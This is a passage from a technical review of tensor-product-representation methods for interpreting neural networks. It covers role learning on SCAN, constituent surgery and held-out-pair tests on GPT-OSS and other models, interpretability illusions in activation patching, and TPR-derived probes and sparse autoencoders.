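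Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced constituent surgery and a way to fit a TPR without choosing a role scheme first. Their role learner, ROLE, contains an LSTM that reads the input and gives each word a role vector by blending vectors from a dictionary of roles, as in TPRN. The rest of ROLE is an ordinary fitted TPR, and training adjusts both parts together. Penalties adapted from TPRN encourage a single role for each word and discourage giving two words in one input the same role.

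Soulos and colleagues first tried ROLE on two encoders they had built as TPRs, so they knew the correct roles. ROLE recovered the left-to-right roles perfectly. For tree roles, the decoder was right 98.61% of the time with ROLE's vectors and 98.62% with the encoder's own, but the learned roles scored only 0.815 for their match to the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Nearly perfect substitution accuracy therefore does not guarantee that ROLE has found the roles the network uses.

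They then studied a network whose roles nobody knew. SCAN is an artificial language of 20,910 commands that a network translates into actions. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping, and "jump around left" means turning left and jumping, four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a command, "and" joins two commands, and "after" joins them in reverse order. An ordinary GRU with a hidden state of 100 numbers translated 98.47% of test commands correctly. Soulos and colleagues gave ROLE 50 roles to assign freely and compared it with the usual role schemes.

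| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, blends of roles allowed | 94.83% |
| Learned, one role per word, TPR fitted again | 92.44% |
| Learned, one role per word, TPR not fitted again | 81.71% |
| Neighbours | 44.00% |
| Bidirectional | 10.72% |
| Right-to-left | 6.96% |
| Left-to-right | 6.68% |
| Bag-of-words | 4.52% |
| Tree | 4.31% |

Without learned roles, a researcher would have concluded that this GRU had no TPR structure. The top figure calls for some caution. ROLE processes the whole command before it assigns roles, so a blend of 50 role vectors could carry much information about the other words. The second figure is more convincing because in that case each word gets exactly one role. ROLE also used only 16 of its 50 roles.

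### What the learned roles meant

ROLE's roles have numbers instead of names, so Soulos and colleagues had to work out their meaning. They wrote 47 rules by hand that predict which role each word will get. The rules were right about every word in 98.7% of commands, and did equally well on commands that the researchers had not used when writing them. For "jump around left after walk thrice", they give

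| jump | around | left | after | walk | thrice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 36 | 8 | 17 | 4 | 46 |

In commands with "after", role 8 belongs to the last word before it and role 46 to the last word of the whole command. These positions are useful because "twice" or "thrice", if present, always comes last in its part of the command. Role 30 appears only on the word "and", while role 17 appears in every command with "after" and in no others. A decoder could therefore use these two roles to determine whether a command has one part or two, and in which order to carry them out. Soulos and colleagues stress that the GRU's decoder could work this way but does not necessarily do so.

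However, each role's name is accurate only in certain commands. Role 46 marks the action word, such as "jump", in a single command without "twice" or "thrice", and role 8 marks "opposite" in a single command that ends in "twice". Role 2 appears in eight rules. Soulos and colleagues concede that, although each rule is easy to state, the scheme as a whole is not transparent. They suggest that its complexity may explain why such networks often fail on kinds of SCAN command absent from their training.

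They also make a rare direct comparison with the ordinary hidden state. Describing what activates each of the GRU's 100 units would take 200 lines at two lines per unit, which they consider very optimistic. That is about four times as many lines as their 47 rules. But the 200 is a guess, and the rules predict only the roles, so calculating the hidden state also requires the filler vectors, the role vectors and W.

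### Surgery on SCAN commands

In one example, Soulos and colleagues started from the GRU's state for "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and changed "run" to "look", "jump" to "walk", "left" to "right", "twice" to "thrice" and "opposite" to "around", one after another. The decoder produced the correct actions after each of the five edits. They swapped only words of the same grammatical category, and left "and" and "after" unchanged because changing them would alter many other roles. When their rules implied that an edit changed another word's role, they updated that word's contribution too.

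In a workshop version of the paper, Soulos and colleagues report that the GRU's accuracy was 98.5% without edits and stayed above 83% for any number of successive edits. A series counted as correct only if the output was right at every step. Errors in the fit need not accumulate, because each new edit subtracts what the last edit in that place added. The state after any number of edits is therefore the fitted code for the current command plus the fitting error e from the original command.

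Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the parts of a TPR cannot cause anything, and these edits are evidence against that. But the edits are not evidence that a word has the same filler vector in every role, because SCAN has only 13 words and each filler vector had 100 numbers, so the fit could have become a lookup table of word-role pairs.

ROLE was less successful with the four sentence encoders from the 2018 study. It had a lower squared error than every hand-made scheme for three of them, though for InferSent it was only slightly better than bag-of-words roles (0.000405 against 0.000434). For Skip-thought, bag-of-words roles did best. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence that these encoders represent sentences compositionally.

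### Letters and final periods

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues used TPRs with bidirectional roles to edit the representations of networks that copy, reverse and interleave letters. Accuracy was nearly perfect across 1,000 edits for each MLP, GRU and bottleneck Transformer. They left out the ordinary Transformers, where an edit would have replaced a whole vector instead of one part of it.

To test the state at the final period, they used lists of five nouns and sentences with two clauses, such as "The spy helped the poet, and the baker called the teacher." They replaced one noun at a time, and the decoders wrote the edited text almost as reliably as they reproduced unedited text. Because these decoders are again separate networks, the result shows that the nouns in a period's state are separable, but not that the language model uses them.

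### Changing fillers and roles in GPT-OSS

Editing GPT-OSS takes more work because, under the role scheme that fitted best, every token's state contains a term for each earlier token. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", McCoy and colleagues had to edit the states at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the period. In each state, they subtracted "spy" and added "astronaut" in the appropriate pair role, such as "subject noun seen from the verb". Across 25 layers, changing one word meant editing 125 states.

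They tried 31 types of edit on the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, and GPT-OSS gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases on average. Some edits changed a filler and others moved a filler to a new role:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change an element of a Python list | 0.99 |
| Change how often a program repeats a list | 1.00 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
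| Change which variable the function receives | 0.96 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

In the arithmetic example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34. One role edit used the input "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Subtracting "polite" as object adjective and adding it as subject adjective made GPT-OSS respond as if the economists were the polite ones. Moving a relative clause means editing many pairs at once. When the task is to put the sentence into the present tense, the move can also require a different verb form, because the clause's verb now has to agree with another noun. GPT-OSS usually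 made that change too.

These examples score above average. If each figure in the table stands for one type of edit, the other 21 types average about 0.87. McCoy and colleagues take the gap between 0.903 and 1 as support for limitivism, since a true symbol system would respond correctly to every edit. But an inaccurate edit vector would also lower the score, and so would GPT-OSS's ordinary mistakes, which affect about a quarter of syllogisms. The gap would be stronger evidence if it remained after accounting for both.

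The role edits are impressive because the tokens themselves stay where they are. GPT-OSS does not add a position code to its states and uses positions only when it compares tokens during attention. The edits must therefore have changed something the network had learned to put in its states, rather than a ready-made position vector.

### Editing only the word itself

McCoy and colleagues repeated the edits on only the target word's own states, leaving its traces in later tokens unchanged. Filler edits mostly worked almost as well as before, but role edits became much less accurate.

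A likely explanation is that GPT-OSS gets a word's identity from the word's own token. When it writes its answer and needs the subject noun, attention can go back to the token where "astronaut" replaced "spy", so traces of "spy" elsewhere matter little. A role is a relation to other words, and those words' states record it too. If an edit makes "polite" a subject adjective only at its own token, the state at "tourists" still contains "polite" as the object's adjective, and the state at "economists" contains nothing about it. GPT-OSS then has conflicting information about who is polite. McCoy and colleagues conclude that it stores identity fairly locally and structure across many tokens.

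A reader can probably tell which word a state represents by looking at that word's token, but to find out how the sentence fits together they would have to examine the states of several words.

### Structure or word order?

Bidirectional roles had fitted GPT-OSS nearly as well as grammatical roles on the language tasks, so an edit that seems to turn an object adjective into a subject adjective might only shift a word by a few places. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as these:

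- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, making the librarian the popular one moves "popular" from fifth to eighth place. The moves differ grammatically, because "librarian" is the object of the verb in one sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the other. The researchers applied each sentence's edit to the other sentence. If the edits changed only word order, they should be interchangeable.

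In each cell below, the first figure is for sentences with the phrase or clause attached to the subject, and the second is for sentences with it attached to the object.

| Task | Attached phrase | Adjective moves | Sentence's own edit | Other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Later | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.00 |
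| Tense | Prepositional phrase | Later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Tense | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Passive | Relative clause | Later | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Passive | Relative clause | Earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.07 |
| Tense | Relative clause | Later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
| Tense | Relative clause | Earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |

For prepositional phrases, an edit that matches the word order but not the grammar almost never works. For relative clauses, the wrong edit is always less accurate than the right one, but in one case it still succeeds 61% of the time. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the edits depend on sentence structure, which is fair for the set as a whole. In some sentences with relative clauses, though, the edits' success seems to depend partly on word order or something else the two edits share.

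### Edits that work through an unused direction

An edit can produce the predicted output without changing anything the network normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen with activation patching, which copies part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One of its components has a state of two numbers, (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. The first number differs between the prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but raising it would make the model write "Paris". The model normally gets the city from a different part of the network.

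Now a researcher patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The patch leaves the rest of the Colosseum's state as it was, but gives it the Eiffel Tower's value along v:

(−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The model writes "Paris" because the patch used a difference that has no effect to switch on a number that is normally inactive. As a result, v only appears to store the city, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. They found a real case in a task where a language model must choose the right name to complete a sentence. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

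They had found the direction with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the alignment for a causal abstraction test (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). Because this method selects directions by the effect of changing them, it can select one like v.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this objection in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe a case where such patching did find a direction that the model uses, and they consider the main channel between a transformer's layers less prone to the problem than the inside of an MLP layer.

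### Which controls answer the objection

The best protection in constituent surgery is that researchers derive the edit from a TPR fitted to the network's states without regard to the output. In the two-number example, changing "Colosseum" to "Eiffel Tower" in the fitted TPR would add (2, 0), because the second number never varies. The edited state would be (1, 0), the Eiffel Tower's own state, and the model would still write "Rome". Researchers would correctly conclude that this component does not determine the answer.

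This protection depends on how accurate the fit is. Even a small error along a normally inactive direction could matter if later layers are very sensitive to it. The edited state also combines the edit with e from the original input, and the network may never produce that combination on its own.

The location of the edits also makes illusions less likely. In the letter and SCAN networks, the decoder receives only the state that the researchers edit, so the information it normally uses must be there. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues edited the states that pass from layer to layer, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions. But they edited all 25 layers at once, so a successful edit does not show at which layers GPT-OSS uses the information.

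Swapping the edits between sentences rules out the possibility that any large enough push towards "popular librarian" would produce the intended output. The edits could still work through directions the network doesn't normally use, since such directions could also respond to grammar. Comparing edits to one token with edits to many doesn't rule this out either, because it tests only where the information is.

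The equation for surgery predicts a state as well as an output, so a researcher could easily add a more direct control by running the network on the edited input and comparing its real state with the edited one. If the two states for QMU are close, especially along the directions to which later layers are most sensitive, then the edit has not activated anything unusual. Both groups scored their edits by the output alone.

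## Testing the decomposition on symbol and position pairs it never saw

Successful edits show that a researcher can exchange one filler-role pair for another. A lookup table with a separate vector for each pair would allow the same edits if every pair appeared in the fitting data. To rule out such a table, McCoy and colleagues fitted the TPR without some pairs, then tested it on texts that contained them.

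### Leaving pairs out of the fit

Suppose the fitting data never have C in third place. As with "bird" in the earlier example, the fitted TPR can be used to calculate the missing vector if the network represents C as a weighted sum of the vectors for other letters, with the same weights in every position. In a lookup table, the entry for C in third place is independent of the others, so fitting never adjusts it and it keeps its arbitrary starting value.

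If the letter vectors are linearly independent and the position vectors are too, the other pairs provide no information about C in third place, even if the network does multiply letter vectors by position vectors. Passing the test is therefore evidence that a network has shared parts, but a network that has them may still fail.

McCoy and colleagues withheld symbol and position pairs only when fitting the TPR. The network itself had been trained on all of them, so the test is about how the network organises its representations, not whether it can generalise to new combinations.

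For the letter networks, the researchers fitted the decomposition to lists in which A never came first, B never came second, and so on up to F, which never came sixth. Third place in a six-letter list is also fourth from the end, so they excluded lists of any length with C fourth from the end, and did the same for the other five letters. Otherwise, if the network counts positions from the right, the fit could have learned about C in that position from shorter lists.

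Tests on language need stricter precautions. If "doctor" never appears as the subject but often appears as the second word in another role, those sentences could reveal how a network that partly tracks word order encodes "doctor" as a subject. McCoy and colleagues therefore used fixed templates, in which each grammatical role always has the same position. For example, when GPT-OSS had to put sentences into the passive, every subject and object had the same form as "The librarian behind the painter who advised the reporter".

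### The baseline for guessing

Take a copying network and the list A, M, C, D, Q, W, where the fit has never seen A first, C third or D fourth. It can place M, Q and W correctly. Suppose it also conveys that A, C and D are in the list, but not where. Three letters could go in the first empty slot, two in the next and one in the last, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements. Only one is right, so guessing succeeds one time in six. For n withheld pairs, the baseline is

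1/n!

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The baseline is 1 for one withheld pair, 1/2 for two, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. With a single withheld pair, the leftover letter has only one place to go, so success proves nothing.

This baseline may overstate how well a lookup table would do, because the table might not show which letters are missing. Guessing each of the three letters from the whole alphabet would succeed only once in 26³ = 17,576 attempts.

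### Discouraging a lookup table during fitting

Even if a network has shared parts, a fitted TPR with long enough vectors may store each pair separately instead of finding them. Making the vectors shorter would prevent this, but vectors that are too short could not describe the network's states. McCoy and colleagues instead added a penalty for using many dimensions:

loss = squared error + λ Σ_k ‖F_k‖ + λ Σ_k ‖R_k‖

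F_k is the list of the kth numbers in all the filler vectors, R_k is the same for the role vectors, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Two fillers with the vectors (3, 0) and (4, 0) have F_1 = (3, 4) and F_2 = (0, 0), so their penalty is λ(5 + 0) = 5λ. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4) contain the same nonzero numbers but use two dimensions, so their penalty is λ(3 + 4) = 7λ. The penalty is therefore lower when fillers share dimensions, which makes some of them weighted sums of others. The researchers chose λ using one set of withheld pairs and ran the final test on another.

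### Two artificial networks as controls

McCoy and colleagues checked the method on two encoders whose structure they knew. One computed a TPR, and the other assigned an independent random vector to each letter-position pair and summed the vectors for the pairs in each list. They froze both encoders at their random starting values, because training might have made the separate vectors systematic, and trained a Transformer decoder to copy lists from each. All ten runs of both networks copied more than 99% of lists correctly.

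Fitted TPRs worked well for both the TPR encoder and the network with no shared parts when tested on symbol and position pairs they had seen. This confirms that ordinary substitution accuracy cannot rule out a lookup table. On withheld pairs, the fitted TPRs still worked for the TPR encoder but failed completely for the network with no shared parts.

### Results for letters and language models

The following accuracies are for six-letter lists with two withheld pairs, where the baseline is 0.50. Figures in brackets are without the penalty.

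| Network | Copying | Reversing | Interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| GRU | 0.98 (0.77) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.88 (0.70) |
| Bottleneck Transformer | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.92 (0.90) | 0.97 (0.54) |
| Transformer | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |

These figures may be slightly too high, because they come from the pairs used to choose λ. The final test used other letters and withheld up to four pairs per list. With the larger numbers of withheld pairs, average accuracy was well above the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all ten runs for some combinations, but varied widely between runs for others.

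Only the ordinary Transformer trained to interleave failed, despite its perfect score in the table. Its failure must depend on which pairs the researchers withheld, or how many. They also ran its final test without the penalty, because it had done perfectly without one before, and this may have contributed to the failure.

For the language models, McCoy and colleagues again report accuracies from the pairs used to choose λ:

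| States fitted | Withheld pairs | Baseline | Without penalty | With best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, final period | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1, final period | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 2, final period | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS, Python programs | 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
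| GPT-OSS, passives, tense and questions | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The paper labels the period texts as sentences, but they were probably lists, since its sentences have only four noun positions.)

The zeros for the period states suggest that fits without the penalty became lookup tables, which their large filler vectors made possible. With the penalty, the same kind of fit predicted most of the unseen combinations, so the shared structure must have been in the states already. In the final test, all seven models scored well above the baseline at their middle layers, but some scored at or below it at the first layer.

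Arithmetic is the only GPT-OSS task on which the decomposition did not clearly beat the baseline in the final test. Even its score of 0.43 overstates the result, because swapping two withheld digits doesn't change the answer when they are the two factors of a product. The score may be low because GPT-OSS represents the ten digits with nearly independent vectors, which would make withheld pairs unpredictable even if the model binds digits to positions. The fit also had less data, because the researchers withheld three digits from each position.

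### Sharing that comes with the architecture

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks combine fillers and roles systematically. For some of them, much of this could come from the architecture instead of training. The MLP looks up each letter in a single table of ten-number vectors, whatever the letter's position, and lays the vectors side by side. Before the nonlinear step, its hidden state for a six-letter list is

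M_1 e(x_1) + M_2 e(x_2) + … + M_6 e(x_6) + c

where e(x) is the vector for letter x, M_p is the block of weights for position p, and c is a constant. This is already a linearly transformed TPR with left-to-right roles, even if all the weights are random. With 26 letters in ten dimensions, most letters are also weighted sums of others, with the same weights in every position. An untrained MLP might therefore pass the test.

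GPT-OSS likewise starts with the same vector for a word wherever it appears, and passes that vector on from layer to layer. The period states are a harder case, because information about the nouns has to reach the period from other tokens. McCoy and colleagues don't report results for this test on untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of the sharing the networks learned.

The origin matters less to someone who only wants to read the states. If the decomposition passes, what they learn about "librarian" in some positions carries over to others, and the correct outputs show that the decoder, or GPT-OSS itself, can use the predicted state. Because the templates were fixed, the test doesn't show whether this extends to different sentence structures. The researchers also replaced whole states in this test and don't report constituent surgery with a withheld pair, which would show whether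 a network responds correctly when only that pair changes.

### Systematic codes without systematic behaviour

These results seem to conflict with many findings that networks handle familiar words poorly in new positions. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog" appeared in one training sentence, as a subject, and the test sentences used it as an object. A Transformer translated 31% of these correctly, an LSTM 18% and a bidirectional LSTM 5%, although all three scored at least 96% on ordinary test sentences.

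The task was hard partly because the word was rare. With 100 training sentences for each such word instead of one, the three scores rose to 86%, 91% and 93%. More examples did not help with whole phrases. Networks that had seen phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects scored 0% when such phrases were subjects. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that incidental details of how the formulas are written strongly affect scores on this benchmark.

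Kim and Linzen withheld pairs from the network's training data, which never included "hedgehog" as an object. The GPT-OSS experiment withheld pairs only from the data used to fit the decomposition, since the model's own training data almost certainly included "librarian" in every common grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a systematic code only for the combinations in its training data.

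Their illustration is word2vec, an older system that learns one vector per word. Its vectors roughly satisfy

king − man + woman = queen

Later researchers questioned how well equations such as "king − man + woman = queen" hold for word2vec's vectors, but the argument only requires that they could hold. Nothing in word2vec's design makes related words have related vectors, because the system is a table that training fills in. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, its vector would keep its random starting value and the equation would fail. Word2vec would have systematic vectors for familiar words but could not extend the pattern to a new one.

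The comparison fits less well for a network that computes its states from shared parts. In the MLP, training on C in other positions adjusts e(C), and training on other letters in third place adjusts M_3, so the sum extends to C in third place without training on that pair. Such a network could still fail because its decoder was never trained to produce C there.

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the gap between familiar and new combinations persists in networks trained from scratch for such tests. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) presents a hand-written program that a Transformer can run. The program perfectly solved every kind of new combination in a variant of Kim and Linzen's task except phrases moved from object to subject, where it scored 92%. The architecture therefore allows the right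 behaviour, even if training often fails to produce it.

*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) studied a Transformer trained to learn invented languages from a few examples. The network correctly answered 95.2% of new queries in the standard test, but most of those queries only put new symbols into familiar structures. In one experiment, the examples included a rule that swaps two strings. With inputs of seven symbols, the network applied the rule correctly 74–78% of the time if either string was a single symbol, but only 36–51% if both were longer.

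A possible cause is that networks encode the same thing differently when reading it than when predicting it. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained transformers on facts such as "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" and asked for Mary Stone's husband. The networks had seen both directions for other couples, but got 0% of the reversed facts right. When each person had a single learned vector instead of a two-part name, similar transformers got most reversed facts right. Wang and Sun suggest that the ordinary networks fail to connect a person they read as the subject of a fact with the same person they predict as the object. This is compatible with the results for GPT-OSS, where the fitted TPRs describe only the states for text the model reads, not what it stores in its weights or predicts.

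An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to link codes and behaviour directly. They measured the error of a simple learned function that predicted the state for a phrase such as "jump twice" from the states of its parts. When they varied the number of meaningless words in the training data, this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar commands. Adding the error to the training objective also improved accuracy, but in that experiment the target was the average of two states that the function received as input. A function that averaged its inputs would have no error on any network, so the improvement is weak evidence that more systematic codes were the cause.

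A more direct experiment would withhold the same pair from both the network and the fitted TPR. For example, a researcher could train a copying network on lists that never have C in third place, fit a TPR to its states, and then give the network a list that does. If the network's state differs from the TPR's prediction, the code does not extend to the new pair. If the state matches but the network still writes the wrong letter, the code extends to the pair but the decoder fails.

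## What tensor-product analysis adds to probes, sparse autoencoders and patching

Researchers usually interpret hidden states with probes, sparse autoencoders or activation patching rather than TPRs. Zhang and McCoy show that a single fitted TPR can be used in place of all three. TPRs might therefore explain why these methods work, but researchers already have the methods, so a TPR also has to reveal something they would otherwise miss.

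### Reading one fact and rebuilding the whole state

A probe predicts a label from the hidden state, while a fitted TPR uses the labels to predict the state itself. In the running-totals code, 2h1 − h2 is a perfect probe for the first word. But it gives the same answer for "cat dog", (4, 7, 10, 11), and "cat cat", (2, 3, 7, 9), so the state can't be recovered from it. Even a full set of perfect probes doesn't show how much of the state is unrelated to the labels they predict. A fitted TPR predicts every number in the state, so its errors show how much of the state it fails to capture.

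The usual measure of those errors is

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the real state, ĥ is the prediction and h̄ is the average state. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from five verbs and 77 occupations that served as subjects and objects. They fitted TPRs with the roles of subject, verb and object to three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They also fitted TPRs to the last-layer state at the period in three language models.

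| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because they were not trained to summarise a sentence at its period. The fixed template allows a more specific explanation, because only three words vary and they completely determine the state. The language-model fits had 256 numbers per filler for 82 words and 4 per role for 3 roles, so they could have found the best possible sum of one vector each for the subject, verb and object. The remaining 26% to 36% of the variation must therefore come either from imperfect fitting or from combinations of words. For example, the state for a pilot who helps a captain may contain something beyond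 the sum of what "pilot", "help" and "captain" each contribute, and a TPR with these roles cannot describe it. Trained probes read all three words from the same states with high accuracy, which did not reveal the unexplained variation.

R² has its own weakness because it counts all variation equally, whether or not the network uses it. The fit to one of Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks had an R² of only 0.83, yet the network's decoder reversed every test list correctly when given the fitted vectors.

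### Four methods from one fitted TPR

Analogies such as king − man + woman = queen also work on whole states. In the running-totals code,

cat dog − cat cat + dog cat = (4, 7, 10, 11) − (2, 3, 7, 9) + (4, 5, 8, 10) = (6, 9, 11, 12) = dog dog

Only the difference between the last two terms on the left matters. It is (2, 2, 1, 1), the change made by replacing "cat" with "dog" in first position. A fitted TPR gives this difference directly, so the researcher needs to run the network once instead of three times.

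Zhang and McCoy build a probe in three steps. They undo W to recover an approximate TPR from the state, multiply it by the unbinding vector for the role, and take the dot product of the result with every known filler vector. For the first word of "cat dog", undoing the running totals gives [[4, 3], [3, 1]] and unbinding gives (1, 2), the vector for "cat". All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single matrix of probe weights:

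W_probe = F (u_jᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺

The rows of F are the filler vectors, u_j is the unbinding vector for role j, I is the identity matrix, and W⁺ is the approximate inverse of W.

A sparse-autoencoder feature is one row of this probe with negative values set to zero. For filler f in role j, its activity is

max(0, f · T u_j)

where T is the recovered TPR. Zhang and McCoy make one such feature for each filler-role pair, and use the pseudoinverse of the feature weights to turn activities back into a state.

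To patch a network so that it treats "linguist" as the subject instead of "actor", researchers change its state by the difference between the two words' contributions in the subject role. This is the same difference as in the analogy, and constituent surgery makes the same edit.

The recipe for features depends on the angles between filler vectors, which the hidden states do not determine. With cat = (1, 2) and dog = (3, 1), the dot product of "cat" with itself is 5, and so is its dot product with "dog". The "cat in first place" feature would therefore have an activity of 5 whichever word came first. Multiplying the fillers by the matrix A from earlier turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the feature then has an activity of 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", even though both TPRs produce exactly the same hidden states. The recipe works well only if the fitting procedure happens to leave the filler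 vectors nearly at right angles to each other. With 128 or more numbers per filler, there is plenty of room for this.

### How the constructed versions perform

Analogies built from a fitted TPR were at least as accurate as ordinary ones. For EmbeddingGemma, the constructed probes matched the trained probes to within 0.2 percentage points. For ModernBERT, the constructed probes were less accurate, identifying the subject 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the trained probe. ModernBERT evidently encoded the information linearly, but inverting the TPR lost some of it.

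For autoencoders, Zhang and McCoy measured R² and feature quality, the chance that a feature is more active on a random sentence containing its concept than on one without it. A useless feature would score 50%. The averages over the six models are:

| Autoencoder | R² | Feature quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 0.98 | 89% |
| Trained with labels | 0.98 | 99% |
| Built from a fitted TPR | 0.96 | 99% |

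The fair comparison is with the autoencoder trained with labels, since the TPR was also fitted using the words and their roles. An ordinary autoencoder has to learn the concepts without labels.

The autoencoders' average R² of 0.96 also measures something different from the TPR's R². For Qwen3-8B, the TPR accounts for 71% of the variation, while the autoencoder built from it reconstructs 99%. The TPR has to predict the state from three words, whereas the autoencoder receives the state itself and only has to preserve most of it using 159 features. Keeping the state's top 159 principal components might preserve as much, but Zhang and McCoy do not report that baseline.

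In the patching experiment, a language model read "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and had to complete it with "actor". The usual patch copies in a state from the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the new state from the old one and the TPR, and measured how far each patch moved the model towards "linguist". Across layers and token positions, the two patches' effects had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in all three language models and differed on average by about 0.001. The correlation alone is weaker evidence because patching has little effect at many positions, but the small average difference confirms that the patches are nearly equivalent.

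### What equal performance shows

Zhang and McCoy conclude that the four methods work because the states have TPR structure. Their derivations show that TPR structure would be enough, but so would a lookup table with a separate vector for each role-filler pair. Analogies and patches require only that changing the subject shifts the state by the same amount whatever the other words are. Probes and features require only that the pair vectors can be told apart.

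The patching fits had 128 numbers per filler and 4 per role, again for 82 words and 3 roles, so they could have become such a table. Because the dataset includes every combination of subject, verb and object, plain averaging gives the best fit. The difference between "linguist" and "actor" as subjects is then the average state over all sentences with "linguist" as subject minus the average over all sentences with "actor" as subject. The fitting used a random 80% of the sentences, which changes this only slightly. A researcher could have made nearly the same patches by subtracting averages, without any tensor products.

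One of Zhang and McCoy's measurements fits this explanation closely. In ModernBERT, the same change of subject caused shifts in different sentences that had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other, where 1 means the same direction. The shift predicted by the TPR had a similarity of 0.94 with them. The average of many vectors that have a similarity of 0.89 with each other has a similarity of about √0.89 = 0.94 with each of them, so the TPR's prediction was about as good as the average shift would have been.

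Zhang and McCoy address the lookup-table objection in a separate test that leaves some noun-role pairs out of the fitting. For the embedding models, they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. R² averaged 0.95 on sentences with a withheld pair and 0.97 on other new sentences. If the fits had learned nothing about "professor" as a subject, R² should have dropped much further, because the subject is one of only three words that vary. This is good evidence that embedding models reuse a noun's representation across roles.

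The same test on recurrent networks is harder to interpret. Substitution accuracy averaged 94% on lists with at least one withheld pair, ranging from 82% for the copying GRU to 100% for both simple recurrent networks. But if the lists were otherwise random, nearly nine in ten contained only one withheld pair, and success with a single withheld pair is weak evidence by the guessing baseline of McCoy and colleagues.

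Zhang and McCoy did not run this test on the three language models they used for patching. The evidence for shared parts in language models still comes mainly from the pairs that McCoy and colleagues withheld, and the near-perfect patching correlation adds little.

### Tensor-product probes for a board game

A TPR can also impose structure on probes directly. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. The network receives only a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next, but linear probes can read the whole board from its hidden states. The probes classify each of the 64 squares as empty, occupied by the player to move, or occupied by the opponent, which takes 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions.

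Lee and colleagues' probe first turns the state h into a matrix B by a learned linear map. It then scores each square s and colour c by

score = r_sᵀ B f_c

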